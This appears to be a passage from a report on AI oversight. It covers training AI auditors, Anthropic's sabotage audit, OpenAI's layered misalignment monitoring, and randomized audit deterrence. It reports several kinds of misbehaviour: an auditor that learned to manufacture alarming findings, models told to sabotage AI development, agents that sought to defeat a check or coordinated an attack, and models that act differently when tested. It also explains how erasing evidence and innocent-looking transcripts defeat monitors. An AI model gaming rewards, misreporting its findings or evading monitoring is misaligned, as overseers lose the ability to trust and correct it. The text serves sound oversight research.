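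All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, so the success rates do not show how often the agent would accuse a harmless model. False accusations are a particular danger when developers train the auditor. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to investigate other models. They first tried two simple rewards, one based on how concerning the target's behaviour looked and the other on whether the auditor found a planted behaviour. Like a model trained on human approval, the auditor could earn a high reward without doing better work, and it learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions it had not established.

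Results were better when a judge compared two investigations of the same target and rewarded the better one. The auditor raised too many false alarms unless some of the targets had no planted behaviours. The best version of Haiku scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for Opus 4.6, a larger Anthropic model. Its investigations also became more realistic, which matters because a model may behave differently if it recognises a test.

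A person working with an AI auditor may still do much better than the AI alone. Intelligibberish's *Anthropic Proves It Can Catch AI Saboteurs* (2026) describes Anthropic's audit of five models, three of which had been instructed to damage the company's AI development. The automated auditor alone caught only one of the three saboteurs. With a human auditor's help, the company identified all three with more than 97% confidence and classified neither of the two ordinary models as a threat. Three saboteurs are too few to estimate a detection rate, and how much a person adds probably depends a lot on who that person is.

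### Monitoring in layers

Developers also need to find misbehaviour while their agents are running. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a monitoring system for the company's internal use of AI. It has four automated layers, followed by people:

1. Activation probes look for signs of trouble in a model's internal activity.
2. An AI model acts as a reviewer.
3. An AI agent investigates.
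4. A further automated investigation follows.
5. Human responders deal with the cases that remain.

Layers like these can reduce the burden of false alarms, because cheap checks can cover everything and slower ones can concentrate on suspicious cases. Suppose that each automated layer passes on 90% of the real faults it receives and 20% of the faultless items, and that the layers make their mistakes independently. These numbers are invented, but they show how the errors combine:

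share of real faults that reach a person = 0.9⁴ = 66%

share of faultless items that reach a person = 0.2⁴ = 0.16%

If 10 of 100,000 transcripts contain a fault, people would receive about 160 false alarms instead of the 5,000 in the previous example. But they would see only six or seven of the ten faults, even though each layer misses at most one in ten. A developer that publishes the detection rate of only one layer therefore gives outsiders little idea of how many faults reach a human responder.

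Real layers do not make their mistakes independently. If a misbehaving agent's actions and reasoning look innocent, every layer that reads the transcript may miss the misbehavior. Probes can help because they use internal activity instead of text, but the blue team found with Baobab that harmless habits can also raise a probe's score.

People respond last, but they can still take up most of the response time. Rein cites an incident in which OpenAI's monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run stopped 2.5 hours after that. A quick alert prevents little harm if the responder needs hours to understand a long transcript or lacks the authority to stop the agent.

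OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, has red teams try to evade it, and audits current internal traffic. The audits are especially important because the first two tests cover only faults that somebody has already seen or imagined. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats monitoring as one of several defences. Others include sandboxes, which restrict what an agent can reach, and safeguards that block actions. These can prevent harm even after a missed alert.

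### Should people stop reading most transcripts?

Hall and Thompson think models will inevitably have to oversee other models. If they are right, people should stop trying to read everything and work on making the AI readers more reliable. They can label random samples to measure the AI's error rates, decide how suspicious a transcript must be before a person sees it, and judge the cases on which AI readers disagree. Measuring a false-alarm rate takes 900 hours, but a developer can then apply the result to millions of similar transcripts.

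Random checks might also discourage misbehaviour. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, start from the economics of law enforcement, in which people obey a rule if the expected penalty is larger than what they would gain by breaking it. In simplified form, the condition is

a × s × L > G

where a is the share of runs that someone audits, s is the chance that an audit detects the violation, L is the penalty and G is the gain. If a developer audits 1% of runs and detects 80% of the violations in them, the penalty must be more than 125 times the gain. A person may be unable to pay such a fine, but a developer writes the objective on which it trains an AI agent and can set the penalty much higher.

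Gans and Holden conclude that rare audits can be enough if the evidence survives attempts to conceal it and the agent cannot learn in advance which runs will be audited. If an agent can erase the evidence, s falls to zero and no penalty is large enough to deter it. Stronger auditing then makes the remaining violations better hidden. The agents in the Hugging Face incident expected a check on how they had obtained their answers and looked for ways to defeat it, although OpenAI's grader did not perform that check.

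The opposing view is that people cannot vouch for an AI reader whose work they cannot check. Albergotti considers the Hugging Face investigation a real-world test of using AI to counter AI, and thinks the AI "came up short". Human labels can measure an AI reader's accuracy only on transcripts that people can judge. If the reader does worse on transcripts too long or complicated for people to judge, the measured error rates will be too low. A deceptive reader would be a more serious problem, because it might recognise the test cases and do honest work only on those.

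People also find it much harder to check what an AI reader has missed than what it has reported. When the AI reports a fault, it can quote the passage for a person to look up in the original record, but a transcript it passes comes with no passage to look up. If a person reads 300 randomly chosen transcripts that the AI has passed and finds no faults, they can rule out a fault rate above 1% among the passed transcripts with 95% confidence. Even if the person overlooks nothing, about 1,000 out of 100,000 passed transcripts could still contain faults.

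So the objection is weaker when an AI reader is searching for evidence than when a developer relies on one to show that nothing is wrong. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had coordinated an attack, and they could support this finding with the agents' own messages. They also looked for large-scale falsification in the transcripts and did not find it, but they had no similar evidence that it was absent and had to rely on AI readers for much of the search.

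A second AI reader from another company might catch some of the first one's mistakes, especially if it works from the original transcripts instead of the first reader's summary. Hall and Thompson are beginning to study whether a model can fairly audit another model from the same company. Even when two unrelated models agree, both may have missed the same fault. To measure how often that happens, people need transcripts whose faults they already know.
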